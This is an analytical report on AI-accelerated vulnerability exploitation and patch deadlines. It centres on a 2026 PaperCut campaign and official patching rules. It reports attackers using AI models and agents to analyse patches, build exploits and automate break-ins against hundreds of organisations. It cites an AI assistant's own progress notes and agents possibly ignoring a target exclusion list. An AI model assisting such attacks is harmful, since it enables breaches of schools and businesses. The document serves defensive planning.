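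Attackers also have to sort good exploits from bad, but AI can help them do it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. GTIG thought managing so many exploits would have been impractical for the group without AI. Large amounts of useless exploit code may therefore slow a hurried amateur or an overworked administrator more than they slow a well-organised group.

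### When attacks begin

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, contains the most detailed recent figures on attacks. It covers vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026.

In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access to their systems. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that GTIG saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The attackers then stole data and installed other malicious programs. Greig gives no evidence that AI wrote the exploits. The attacks may also have begun before Google first noticed them.

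Other attacks have come faster, but not all of them started from a patch. The Linux flaw Dirty Frag became public in May 2026 after someone broke an agreement to keep it secret. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder. No Linux distribution had a patch ready at the time of the disclosure, so attackers could work from the published exploit details instead of comparing patched and unpatched versions.

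The study's totals point to more attacks on patched flaws. GTIG counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, the researchers put most of the growth down to n-days. The monthly averages for zero-days, eight in 2025 and 11 in 2026, allow a rough check:

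| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Zero-days, from the monthly average | about 96 | about 88 |
| N-days, by subtraction | about 31 | about 53 |
| N-days per month | between 2 and 3 | between 6 and 7 |

If the two sets of figures cover the same vulnerabilities, the monthly number of exploited n-days more than doubled, while the number of exploited zero-days rose by just over a third. This supports GTIG's interpretation.

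The cause of the rise is less certain. GTIG described its own explanation, that AI makes n-days the more efficient target, only as "possible". Some of the rise may have happened simply because attackers had more flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Many of the new flaws were also useful to attackers. Half of those that GTIG thought AI had discovered would let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. GTIG attributed the difference largely to researchers pointing their AI systems at important software.

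### Why the average is below zero

The published averages for time-to-exploit seem to show that attackers need no time at all. xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, an essay on a personal website, collected them from Mandiant's and GTIG's reports:

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
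| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The essay projects −10 days for 2026.

The latest averages are negative because they include zero-days. Mixing zero-days with n-days can even move the average in the wrong direction. Take two invented years:

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days, each attacked 15 days before its patch | 3 | 3 |
| N-days | 1, attacked 5 days after its patch | 5, each attacked 1 day after its patch |
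| Sum of the times | −45 + 5 = −40 days | −45 + 5 = −40 days |
| Average | −40 ÷ 4 = −10 days | −40 ÷ 8 = −5 days |

Attackers in year B exploited five times as many patched flaws and did it five times as fast, yet the average rose from −10 to −5 days, which looks like an improvement. The real figures may be heading the same way. On the rough numbers above, zero-days fell from about three-quarters of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 to just over three-fifths in 2026. Other things being equal, that would bring the average closer to zero, even though more attackers were using patches.

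Administrators who want to know how long they have to apply a patch would need the figure for n-days alone, preferably as a median, so that a few very slow or very fast cases don't skew it.

### What zero-day counts measure

People also cite the number of exploited zero-days as evidence of speed. Otto compared August's 22 with an average of 11 a month earlier in 2026. GTIG's September study gives the same average but covers the period through the end of August, so the 11 may already include August's 22. If it does, the other seven months averaged about nine, and August stands out even more. But one month is too little to establish a trend, and the count also rises when defenders get better at spotting attacks.

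None of these numbers measures the time from patch to exploit. Attackers usually exploit a zero-day without a patch to learn from, so a higher count doesn't show how quickly they work once a patch exists. AI could cut patch-to-exploit time from a week to an hour without adding any zero-days.

Open-source software creates one exception, because a fix can appear in the public code before the update is released. If programmers publish a fix on Monday and release the update on Friday, an attacker who reads the fix can strike on Wednesday. That attack counts as a zero-day because it came before the release, even though the attacker learned of the flaw from the fix. The OCaml probes may be an early sign of this. Nobody has published a count of such cases, but if they are becoming common, part of the rise in zero-days comes from attackers comparing patched and unpatched code.

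### Most flaws are never seen in an attack

Time-to-exploit figures also cover only the flaws that somebody exploited. Markovic reported that GTIG had observed attacks on just 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. An average of −7 days therefore describes the few flaws that attackers chose, often because they were easy to exploit or gave access to something valuable.

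xm4ch1ne compares time-to-exploit, which is measured only on exploited flaws, with the 48 to 76 days that organisations take to fix serious flaws in web software, many of which no attacker ever touched. It concludes that attackers have had the advantage since about 2020. The comparison does show that an organisation will patch too late if one of its flaws is among the few that attackers pick, but not that attackers beat defenders to the typical flaw.

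The 0.23 per cent counts only the flaws that Google knew attackers had exploited by the time the study's data ended. Flaws disclosed in late August had been public for only a few days by then, and attackers often return to old flaws. Google also can't see every attack. The share of flaws that attackers will ever exploit is certainly higher, though it would have to be many times higher for most flaws to be exploited.

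The risk is also spread unevenly. GTIG rates a flaw as High Risk if an attacker could exploit it reliably, without overcoming any major obstacle, and do direct and notable harm. Of the 141 flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, 75 had this rating, compared with 28 of the 127 in 2025. Greig reported that about one in seven exploited flaws affected security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

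Based on GTIG's published ratings, attackers exploited roughly one in 25 flaws rated High Risk or worse, and one in 900 of the rest. GTIG rated about 97 per cent of flaws Low or Medium. This estimate depends on that share holding for the 61,000 or so flaws disclosed from January to August, which would put around 1,800 in the higher categories. Google's analysts may raise a flaw's rating after seeing attacks on it, which would exaggerate the difference.

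## The PaperCut attacks of August 2026

Two of the few flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 were in PaperCut NG and PaperCut MF, programs that schools, universities and companies run on their own servers to track and charge for printing. One flaw let anyone change the program's settings without logging in, and the other let anyone who could change the settings run code on the server. Together, they let an attacker without a password run code on a PaperCut server that was reachable from the internet.

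Attackers first used the flaws as zero-days against a few victims, then as n-days against hundreds. PaperCut and several security firms published the dates, and often the times, of events, so readers can work out what a given patching speed would have prevented.

### From the first break-in to the last patch

According to Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026), attackers broke into the networks of two of the security firm's customers, one on 26 August and the other the next day. The first attack lasted under two minutes. PaperCut didn't yet know about the flaws. Its chief executive recalls in PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026) that the first report came from a customer in education at 9:42 a.m. on 27 August, Australian time. Staff first asked whether the customer had missed a patch, but saw signs of something new in the logs. A second organisation reported a similar attack that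 afternoon, and engineers used its logs to reconstruct much more of the method. These may be the same two victims that Huntress saw.

PaperCut released an emergency patch, Release 1, sixteen and a half hours after the first report. The company skipped its manual tests on real printers to save time. The chief executive said it hurried because of a 2023 incident, in which most of the damage came after details of a PaperCut flaw became public and more groups joined the attacks.

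Release 1 didn't fully work. The security firm watchTowr found a way around it on 28 August, according to its *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, and PaperCut brought out Release 2 the same day. Attackers seem to have found the gap too, since some of the requests that later reached watchTowr's decoy servers bypassed Release 1 in the way that Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) describes.

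The table gives times in UTC, ten hours behind the Australian times in PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026). Release 1 therefore falls on 27 August, although many accounts date it to the 28th.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Attackers break into the first victim known to Huntress |
| 26 August, 23:42 | A customer reports a compromised server to PaperCut |
| 27 August, by 10:00 | PaperCut publishes its first warning |
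| 27 August, 16:10 | Release 1, for versions 25 and 26 only |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Release 2 |
| 28 August, 12:08 | Release 2 for version 24 |
| 30 August, about 18:00 | watchTowr's decoys record their first attack |
| 31 August | An attacker using AI begins the largest known campaign |
| 1 September, 08:22 | Release 3 |
| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested releases replace the emergency patches |

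Defenders also built exploits quickly. Huntress reproduced the whole attack by 27 August, within about a day of PaperCut's first warning. It also had evidence from its customers' servers, so its result doesn't show how long the work takes from the patch alone. Neither Huntress nor watchTowr reported using AI, though watchTowr said the wording of an advisory or a comparison of the code is often enough "given enough tokens", the units of text that AI models process.

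### The campaign of 31 August

GreyNoise, a company that records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reported in *Agents Gone Wild* that the attacker behind the largest campaign probably spoke Russian. The attacker started on 31 August with an empty workspace, built a practice network containing a vulnerable copy of PaperCut, and broke into a real organisation just under four hours later. By 9 September, when GreyNoise published its analysis, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers run by 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of the organisations, 204 were in education, which GreyNoise thought reflected who buys PaperCut.

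The attacker got much further into some networks than others:

| What the attacker achieved | Victims |
|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Theft of login details | 280 |
| Theft of secrets from the operating system or network | 147 |
| Full administrator rights over the network | 12 |

GreyNoise found that once the full campaign was running, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Where the attacker gained full control of a network, GreyNoise recorded times of between five and 144 minutes, but these can't include the several days the attacker waited before following up on some break-ins. At an American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control in seven minutes.

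These figures measure what happened after the exploit was ready, so they don't show how long it took to get from patch to exploit. The 26 seconds show how quickly the attacker could use a finished exploit on a list of targets. The seven minutes depend largely on how the school had set up its network. Some of the 12 victims had left Windows flaws from 2021 unpatched, and the attacker used those flaws to gain administrator rights.

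If the school had installed a working patch the day before, the attacker could not have broken in through these flaws. After a break-in, the patch no longer helps, and somebody has to notice and respond within minutes. The school had seven minutes, but some victims had days because the attacker didn't return to their servers straight away.

The four hours are closer to a patch-to-exploit time, but they are counted from when the attacker started work. The attacker reached a first victim roughly three and a half to four and a half days after Release 1, and nearly all of that time passed before the work began.

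### How much of the work AI did

Press accounts differ on who wrote the exploit. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reported that the attacker built it and then had AI agents carry out the break-ins. The Hacker News (2026), in *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, reported that the attacker used AI to devise the exploits. GreyNoise wrote that the attacker used AI "to develop, test, and use exploits", which supports the second account, but didn't specify how the attacker and the AI divided the work.

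The security firm Blackpoint found the attacker's files on an unprotected server. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, says they included dated notes in which an AI assistant appeared to record its progress for a user. The notes listed finished work, obstacles and next steps, and one described a long scan as "interrupted by user". The earliest note, from 31 August, covered collecting PaperCut's advisories, looking for published research and comparing patched with unpatched copies of the program, which means an AI did at least part of the patch comparison.

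The attacker also had help that didn't exist when Release 1 came out. Knowledge of the flaws was spreading by 30 August, and on 31 August Rapid7 noted that Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, had a module for exploiting them. Blackpoint found that the attacker later added this module because the home-made exploit was unreliable on some servers. The four hours therefore don't show how long an AI needs to build this exploit from a patch alone.

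GreyNoise told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026). Blackpoint wrote that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". They can both be right, because a person who picks the target, sets the goal and occasionally stops a scan performs very few of the tasks but still directs the operation. This human direction is the main difference from exploit_agent, which was designed to start by itself whenever a patch appeared.

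Even the speed of the break-ins may owe little to AI. The attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, probably by running a conventional program on many servers at once. Blackpoint describes the program that attacked up to 200 targets at a time as ordinary automation, and thinks AI was more useful for working out why attacks had failed and changing the code. One file from 1 September sorted 291 failed targets by cause so that the next attempt could deal with each problem separately.

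GreyNoise saw one sign that the agents had strayed from their instructions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the victims GreyNoise counted were in eight of those countries. Blackpoint, however, found that the attacker changed the list during the campaign, and that a later note excluded Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists. Sixteen of the 20 victims were in those four countries. The attacker may have excluded these countries only after the break-ins, although GreyNoise believes the list dates from earlier campaigns.

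### What faster patching would have changed

Suppose an organisation ran version 25 or 26 on an internet-facing server and had a fixed number of days after Release 1 to install the patch.

| Deadline | Break-ins on 26 and 27 August, before Release 1 | Campaign from 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| One day (28 August) | Not prevented | Probably prevented, if the owner also installed Release 2 |
| Two days (29 August) | Not prevented | Probably prevented with Release 2 |
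| Four days (31 August) | Not prevented | Uncertain, because the deadline fell on the day the campaign began |
| Thirty days (26 September) | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Faster patching could not have helped the victims of the zero-day attacks. An exploit existed at least sixteen and a half hours before Release 1, so even an owner who installed that release immediately had an exposure window of at least that length. Keeping their servers off the public internet would have protected the victims, and this was PaperCut's first request to customers. Because the attacks had started before the patch, the Dutch government's cyber security centre, NCSC (2026), urged organisations to check any PaperCut server that had been reachable from the internet for signs of a break-in.

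In the later campaign, a two-day deadline would have been much safer than a four-day one. An owner who installed Release 2 by 29 August was protected a day before watchTowr's decoys recorded an attack and two days before the large campaign began. One who took all four days was still exposed to the attackers of 30 August and perhaps to the first break-ins of the 31st. Most of the 440 break-ins probably came later, because the earliest record of the full campaign running, against 517 targets, is from 1 September. A four-day deadline would therefore probably have protected many of the victims, but with hardly any margin.

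Waiting thirty days to patch would have left a server exposed for the whole period GreyNoise described. A server that survived the first attempt would still have been at risk, because the attacker's software could retry failed targets up to 100 times while the code improved. PaperCut reported on 10 September that attackers were still targeting unpatched servers reachable from the internet.

The evidence supports only "probably prevented", because GreyNoise didn't publish which version or patch each victim was running. Rapid7 warned on 1 September that servers with only Release 1 or Release 2 were "not fully protected". PaperCut said that Release 3 blocked further methods it had seen attackers use, so Release 2 may not have stopped every attack. But an exploit built by comparing patched and unpatched copies uses the flaw that the patch removes, so Release 2 should have stopped at least that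 exploit.

An owner could also meet a one-day deadline and still be vulnerable. Attackers could get around Release 1, so an owner who installed it within hours had to install another patch the next day. Release 3 followed four days later and also repaired a common login method and some connections to older databases, which the earlier emergency patches had broken. When a maker replaces an emergency patch, the deadline has to restart with the replacement.

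Checking whether a server had the right patch was harder than usual. The emergency patches had the same version number as the unpatched program, so PaperCut's security notice stayed on the screen even after an owner installed them. Tracking fixes by their entries in the public CVE catalogue could also mislead, because PaperCut grouped several flaws, and later the ways around their patches, under the same CVE numbers (Bazydlo, 2026, *Death By A Thousand PaperCuts*). An organisation might therefore have marked a number as fixed after Release 1 and missed the later changes. The reliable check was the exact build number, which PaperCut added to its download links on 1 September.

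Many owners had no patch to install. The second victim Huntress saw was running version 24, which had no patch until the following day. Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47 per cent ran version 23 or older, for which PaperCut never released a patch. If GreyNoise's victims had the same mix of versions, about 200 of the 440 servers needed a full upgrade to a newer version, which takes more planning than a patch. A two-day deadline was realistic for these owners only if they had kept the program up to date or could take the server off the internet while they upgraded.

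Waiting for official confirmation would also have taken too long. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 31 August, the day the large campaign began. An owner who started planning then would have been competing with an attacker who needed less than four hours.

The attacker could also have started sooner. If a system like exploit_agent had been watching PaperCut and had needed the same four hours, it would have had an exploit by about 20:10 UTC on 27 August. An owner who took the full day to patch would then have been exposed to it for 20 hours, and one who took two days would have been exposed for 44. The exploit might have taken longer to build then, because less research had been published. But owners had days to patch mostly because the attacker started late, and organisations setting patch deadlines can't count on the next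 attacker waiting as long.

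## Deciding what to patch first and how fast

Few organisations can install every patch on the day it comes out. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud chief operating officer deSouza (2026) observed that most organisations couldn't fix every flaw even before AI-enabled threats made the problem worse.

Most patches can wait, however. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA tested its new patching rules on one large federal agency, only 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, and 60 per cent could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. It is hard to pick out the urgent 1 per cent within hours, before anyone knows which flaws attackers will use.

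### The steps in order

1. List what the organisation runs, with the version and a named owner for each system.
2. Mark the internet-facing systems.
3. Match each new patch to the list.
4. Rank the matches by risk.
5. Set a deadline for each class of risk, counted from the patch's release.
6. Install the patch, or restrict access to the system until someone can install it.
7. Verify that the patched version is running. If attacks began before the patch, look for signs of a break-in too.

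An organization needs a list of its systems and software before a patch comes out. If an exploit takes a day to build, nobody has time to ask every department whether it runs a particular print-management program. DeSouza recommends a continuously and automatically updated inventory that covers network equipment and cloud systems as well as laptops and servers, because staff can't keep a spreadsheet current. The inventory also needs to name each system's owner, because somebody has to approve the downtime.

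A server is internet-facing if strangers can reach it over a public network, wherever it is, so a rented cloud machine may qualify while one in the office basement may not. CISA's new rules (2026) require federal agencies to tag every such system and confirm their public addresses and domain names every quarter.

Matching patches by product and version is safest. Many tools match them by CVE number, but fixes for open-source software are often public days or weeks before the CVE entry is published.

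DeSouza also advises organisations to approve in advance a simple procedure for cutting off public access to a system under attack. Otherwise, an administrator who sees a warning on a Saturday may spend the day looking for someone with the authority to do it.

### Which ranking signals arrive in time

Four kinds of information can help an administrator decide which patch to install first.

| Signal | What it measures | When it is available | Main weakness |
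|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score | How much harm an exploit could do, and how easily | Usually at disclosure | Usually ignores where the system is and whether anyone is attacking it |
| List of known-exploited flaws | Attacks that somebody has confirmed | After attacks begin | Always late for the first victims |
| Predicted likelihood of exploitation | The estimated chance of attacks in the near future | Soon after the catalogue entry | Has little evidence to work from in the first hours |
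| Reachability | Whether an outsider can get to the system | Before the patch exists | Depends on an accurate inventory |

The best-known list is CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). A listing is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the catalogue is a poor early warning when exploits appear within a day. CISA listed the PaperCut flaws on 31 August, five days after the first known break-in. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions expects this lag to be the most likely weak point for agencies that rely mainly on the list. Administrators should move a patch up when CISA lists the flaw, but they shouldn't wait for a listing before applying an urgent patch.

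Forecasts have a milder form of the same problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. It draws partly on evidence such as published exploit code, which may not exist yet on the day a flaw becomes public. The forecast is more useful a week later, for sorting the many patches that weren't urgent on the first day.

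Severity scores are usually available in time, but they can mislead. Suppose two patches come out on the same morning. One fixes a flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 in a database that only three internal servers can reach, and the other fixes a flaw scored 8.1 in the organisation's public website. The website should be patched first despite its lower score, because anyone can try to attack it, while an attacker would have to get into the network before reaching the database.

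Each score also covers only one flaw, even though attackers can combine flaws. One PaperCut flaw might have looked less urgent because it required access to the program's settings, but the other flaw gave anyone that access. DeSouza expects AI agents to combine minor flaws this way more often, which would make a low score less of a reason to wait.

Reachability is therefore the best signal for the first day. An organisation can establish in advance which of its systems are reachable from the internet, without waiting for anyone to notice an attack. But reachability doesn't help rank internet-facing flaws against each other, so the administrator also has to check whether an attacker needs a login and how much control an exploit would give. Both details are often in the maker's advisory.

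### The deadlines official bodies have set

On 10 June 2026, CISA changed its patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. Its 2021 directive had given them 14 days to fix nearly every flaw newly added to the KEV list. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) instead sets the deadline by four yes-or-no questions. Agencies must determine for themselves whether the system is publicly exposed. CISA publishes the answers to the other three: whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether an exploit gives total rather than partial control.

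The 16 combinations, as laid out in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, fit in one table.

| What an exploit gives | Internet-facing, on the KEV list | Internet-facing, not on the list | Internal, on the list | Internal, not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total control, automatable | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
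| Total control, not automatable | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Partial control, automatable | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Partial control, not automatable | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |

(The security company Tenable describes the strictest class more loosely. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every listed flaw that gives total control in it, but an internal system gets 14 days if attackers can't automate the attack.)

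The table's deadlines depend heavily on the KEV list, the latest of the signals. In seven of the eight pairs of cells that differ only in whether the flaw is on the list, a listing shortens the deadline. The exception is an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internet-facing system. Its deadline is three days even before it is listed, which is sensible because attackers would choose this kind of flaw. Two neighbouring cells are more worrying because they give the agency 14 days to patch an unlisted flaw on an internet-facing system. These cells cover flaws that give total control but aren't automatable, and flaws that are automatable but give only partial control.

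AI may also change the answers. CERT/CC counts an attack as automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to running the exploit. Exploit_agent was an attempt to automate much of this for web applications. As such systems improve, an answer of "no" may become wrong within a year.

Before CISA lists a flaw of the most dangerous kind, taking the affected server off the internet extends the patching deadline from three days to 60. Once CISA has listed the flaw, the deadline is three days even for an internal server, because an intruder may already be inside the network.

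The PaperCut attacks show how little margin a three-day deadline can leave. Together, the two flaws gave attackers total control of an internet-facing server, and the attackers automated the break-ins, so the three-day class would have applied even before the listing. A deadline counted from Release 1 would have expired at 16:10 UTC on 30 August, about two hours before watchTowr's decoys recorded their first attack. That was a Sunday, and a team that left the job until Monday would have been patching on the day the large campaign began. The older 14-day rule, counted from the listing, would have given teams until 14 September.

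VulnCheck reported that agencies have 180 days from the directive's issue to meet the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to.

India's national computer emergency team has published much shorter targets. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, lists these:

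- 12 hours, "where feasible", for a known-exploited flaw on internet-facing and especially valuable systems
- One day for any other critical flaw that outsiders can reach, or for a known-exploited flaw on an internal system
- Three days for a critical flaw on a high-value internal system
- Five days for other high-severity flaws

CERT-In calls these timelines "indicative", and an organisation can meet the 12-hour one by containing the problem or taking the system off the internet instead of installing a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, "India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws", makes the target sound stricter than it is.

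The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave its main warning on 1 May 2026. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* reports that the centre expects AI to expose technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when programmers put quick delivery ahead of sound design. Software makers would then have to fix many old flaws at about the same time. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called this a "patch wave".

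Whitehouse advised security teams to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards to cloud and on-premises systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the centre also wants organisations to install updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Owners should replace systems that are too old to receive patches.

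Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) lists the UK National Cyber Security Centre's patching deadlines as five days for internet-facing services and 14 days for internal ones, with faster action when attacks are under way. The centre has since updated its guidance, so readers should check the current version before quoting these figures. Companies seeking certification under Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme, face a 14-day limit, which Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) told its members in May is "now a hard requirement".

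The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) was already asking organizations to patch some flaws within 48 hours in the November 2023 version of its Essential Eight guidance. The deadline covered flaws in internet-facing services that the vendor rated critical or that had a working exploit. Other flaws in those services had a two-week deadline. The exploit condition is hard to apply now because an attacker's system can build an exploit without anyone else knowing.

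*Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (Shepherd, 2026) describes a deadline for software makers, who will have 30 days to produce a patch after a researcher reports a flaw. It doesn't set a deadline for their customers to install the patch, though the two can be confused.

### Did Google set a 24-hour target?

Faisal attributed the one-day figure to Google's researchers in an article published two weeks after Google's November report. The article did not quote anyone on the figure or link to a passage.

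Google's earlier advice contains no such number. In April, deSouza told organisations to set their own deadlines based on how severe the flaw is, how exposed the system is and how important it is to the business. That month, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, described "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly" in an interview with Mitchell (2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). A Google white paper argues that manual patching alone can't close the gap, but it also sets no deadline in hours.

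So there is no good evidence that Google gave a 24-hour target. Faisal also wrote that researchers had used language models to build PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure. Faisal may have turned that observation into a deadline, though this is a guess. Anyone who needs an official source for a one-day target can cite CERT-In.

One day is still a sensible target for the most dangerous flaws on internet-facing systems. Exploits for simple web flaws can take minutes or hours to build, and three days would barely have been enough for PaperCut. Those are the reasons to adopt the target, rather than the claim that Google set it.

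### Forty servers and one exploit

This example compares patching deadlines by how long they leave servers exposed. An organisation has 40 internet-facing servers that all run the same program, and an attacker has a working exploit 24 hours after the maker releases a patch. Each server is exposed from then until someone installs the patch, and one server exposed for one day counts as one server-day.

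**Monthly patching.** Staff install all patches on one fixed day in each 30-day cycle, but patches come out at random times, so the wait between release and installation is equally likely to be any length from zero to 30 days. One time in 30, staff install the patch within 24 hours of its release, and the servers are never exposed. The other 29 times, the servers are exposed for 14.5 days on average and 29 days at most.

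29/30 × 14.5 days = 14.02 days per server

14.02 × 40 servers = about 561 server-days

**A 48-hour deadline.** If staff use all the time they have, each server is exposed for the second of the two days.

(2 − 1) × 40 = 40 server-days

**Installation at 12 hours.** The patch is in place 12 hours before the exploit exists, so there is no exposure.

If the exploit takes only 30 minutes, or about 0.02 of a day, almost every server is exposed under monthly patching, for an average of 14.98 days each, or 599 server-days in all. With the 48-hour deadline, each server is exposed for 47.5 hours, or 79 server-days in all. With installation at 12 hours, each is exposed for 11.5 hours, or 19 server-days in all.

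| Patching policy | Exploit after 24 hours | Exploit after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 561 server-days | 599 server-days |
| Within 48 hours | 40 | 79 |
| At 12 hours | 0 | 19 |

Moving from monthly patching to a 48-hour deadline removes about 520 server-days of exposure, whether the attacker's exploit takes a day or half an hour to build. The faster exploit adds only about 38 server-days to the monthly total. For an organisation that still patches monthly, leaving that cycle therefore matters far more than knowing how fast exploits can be built. Exploit speed matters much more to an organisation that already patches within hours, because it determines whether the servers are exposed at all.

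The assumption that patches come out at random times fits an organisation that uses software from many makers. Microsoft releases its regular patches on a known day, so staff who schedule their monthly installation for the following weekend wait only a few days to install them, but they may still wait weeks to install other patches.

The 40 server-days are also a worst case for the 48-hour deadline, reached only if staff patch every server at the last moment. If they patch the servers at an even rate over the two days, half are patched before the exploit exists and the rest are exposed for half a day on average, which reduces the total to 10 server-days.

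Attackers never use most flaws, so all 561 server-days of exposure may pass without harm. But an attacker as well equipped as the one behind the PaperCut campaign could strike 25 hours after the release and break into all 40 servers, even under the 48-hour deadline. In that case, the shorter deadline would very probably prevent no more breaches than monthly patching.

The benefit of the shorter deadline therefore depends on when attacks begin. If they begin four days after the release, every server under the 48-hour deadline is already patched. Under monthly patching, there is a 26-in-30 chance that all 40 are still vulnerable. The PaperCut campaign and the BeyondTrust attacks both began at about that point, but attacks using a system like exploit_agent could begin on the first day.

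### How the process fails

The figures for the 40 servers apply only if the organisation knows about all of them and every installation works. In practice, organisations that patch manually often miss servers, and installations often fail.

A server that isn't on the list gets no patch and no deadline. It may be left over from an old project, or a department may have set it up without telling anyone. One such server, missed for 30 days, adds 29 server-days with the 24-hour exploit, which is almost three-quarters of the total for all 40 servers under the 48-hour deadline. Attackers can still find it, because they scan the internet for vulnerable programs. DeSouza notes that organisations with weak patching programmes may fail to patch even their domain controllers, which control who can log in to everything else.

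Installing a patch without testing it can also do damage. PaperCut's early patches broke a login method, and an organisation that depended on it would have lost a working system by installing them. After an experience like that, managers may insist on a week of tests before every installation. If an exploit appears 24 hours after the patch, that week leaves each server exposed for six days, or 240 server-days across 40 servers.

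Installing a patch in stages makes it easier to test it and still finish quickly. Qualys reports that the UK guidance recommends this method, called a canary deployment. Staff could patch two of the 40 servers within an hour of the release, watch them for the rest of the working day and then patch the other 38, all within 12 hours. This test would still miss problems that appear only at the end of the month or under heavy use, so staff also need a way to undo the installation. Hospitals and factories may need longer tests, because a bad patch to a medical device or an industrial controller can injure someone.

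Even a well-tested update is dangerous if an attacker has tampered with it. DeSouza points out that organisations that update their code libraries immediately may install a compromised version, while those that keep a trusted version miss the latest fixes. Staff can reduce the risk by downloading updates only from the maker and checking each file's digital fingerprint before installing it.

Some installations fail without anyone noticing. A server may run out of disk space, or nobody may restart the program, so the old version keeps running in memory, but the management software or a hurried administrator still records the job as done. Suppose staff patch the 40 servers at 12 hours, but four installations fail and nobody finds out until a scan on day 30. With the 24-hour exploit, each of the four is exposed for 29 days, for a total of 116 server-days. That is nearly three times the total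 for a 48-hour deadline when every installation works.

Whoever verifies the work should therefore check the running program, not the installation record. CERT-In recommends scanning again, attempting a controlled break-in and checking the system's settings. Version numbers alone may not be enough. PaperCut's emergency patches, for example, didn't change the program's version number. CISA's strictest class also requires a check for intruders, because a patch doesn't remove anyone who got in earlier.

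The most common problem is that patches arrive faster than people can install them. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026), in a guide to managing vulnerabilities, write that organisations can usually find and rank their flaws but get stuck on applying the patches. Verizon data that CISA officials cited and CyberScoop reported are consistent with this. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. The KEV list covers flaws that attackers are known to be using, so a lack of warning can't be the whole explanation.

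A small shortfall in patching capacity soon becomes a long delay. Suppose a team can install 100 patches a week while 120 arrive. After ten weeks, 200 patches are waiting. If the team works in order of arrival, a new patch waits two weeks, so the team can't meet a 48-hour deadline for any of them. If 1 per cent of new patches are urgent, as at the agency CISA examined, the team can move one or two to the front each week and install them the same day. The other patches wait slightly longer, and the backlog keeps growing.

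Ranking works only while few patches are urgent, and the patch wave may make many more of them urgent. The UK centre advises teams to expect critical updates rather than routine ones, according to the summary in eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026). If 30 of the team's 120 weekly patches needed installing within a day, the team could still keep up, provided they didn't all arrive at once. But most of Microsoft's fixes arrive together, on Patch Tuesday. If 30 urgent patches arrived together, a team that can install 20 in a working day would miss a one-day deadline for 10 of them, even if it ranked them perfectly.

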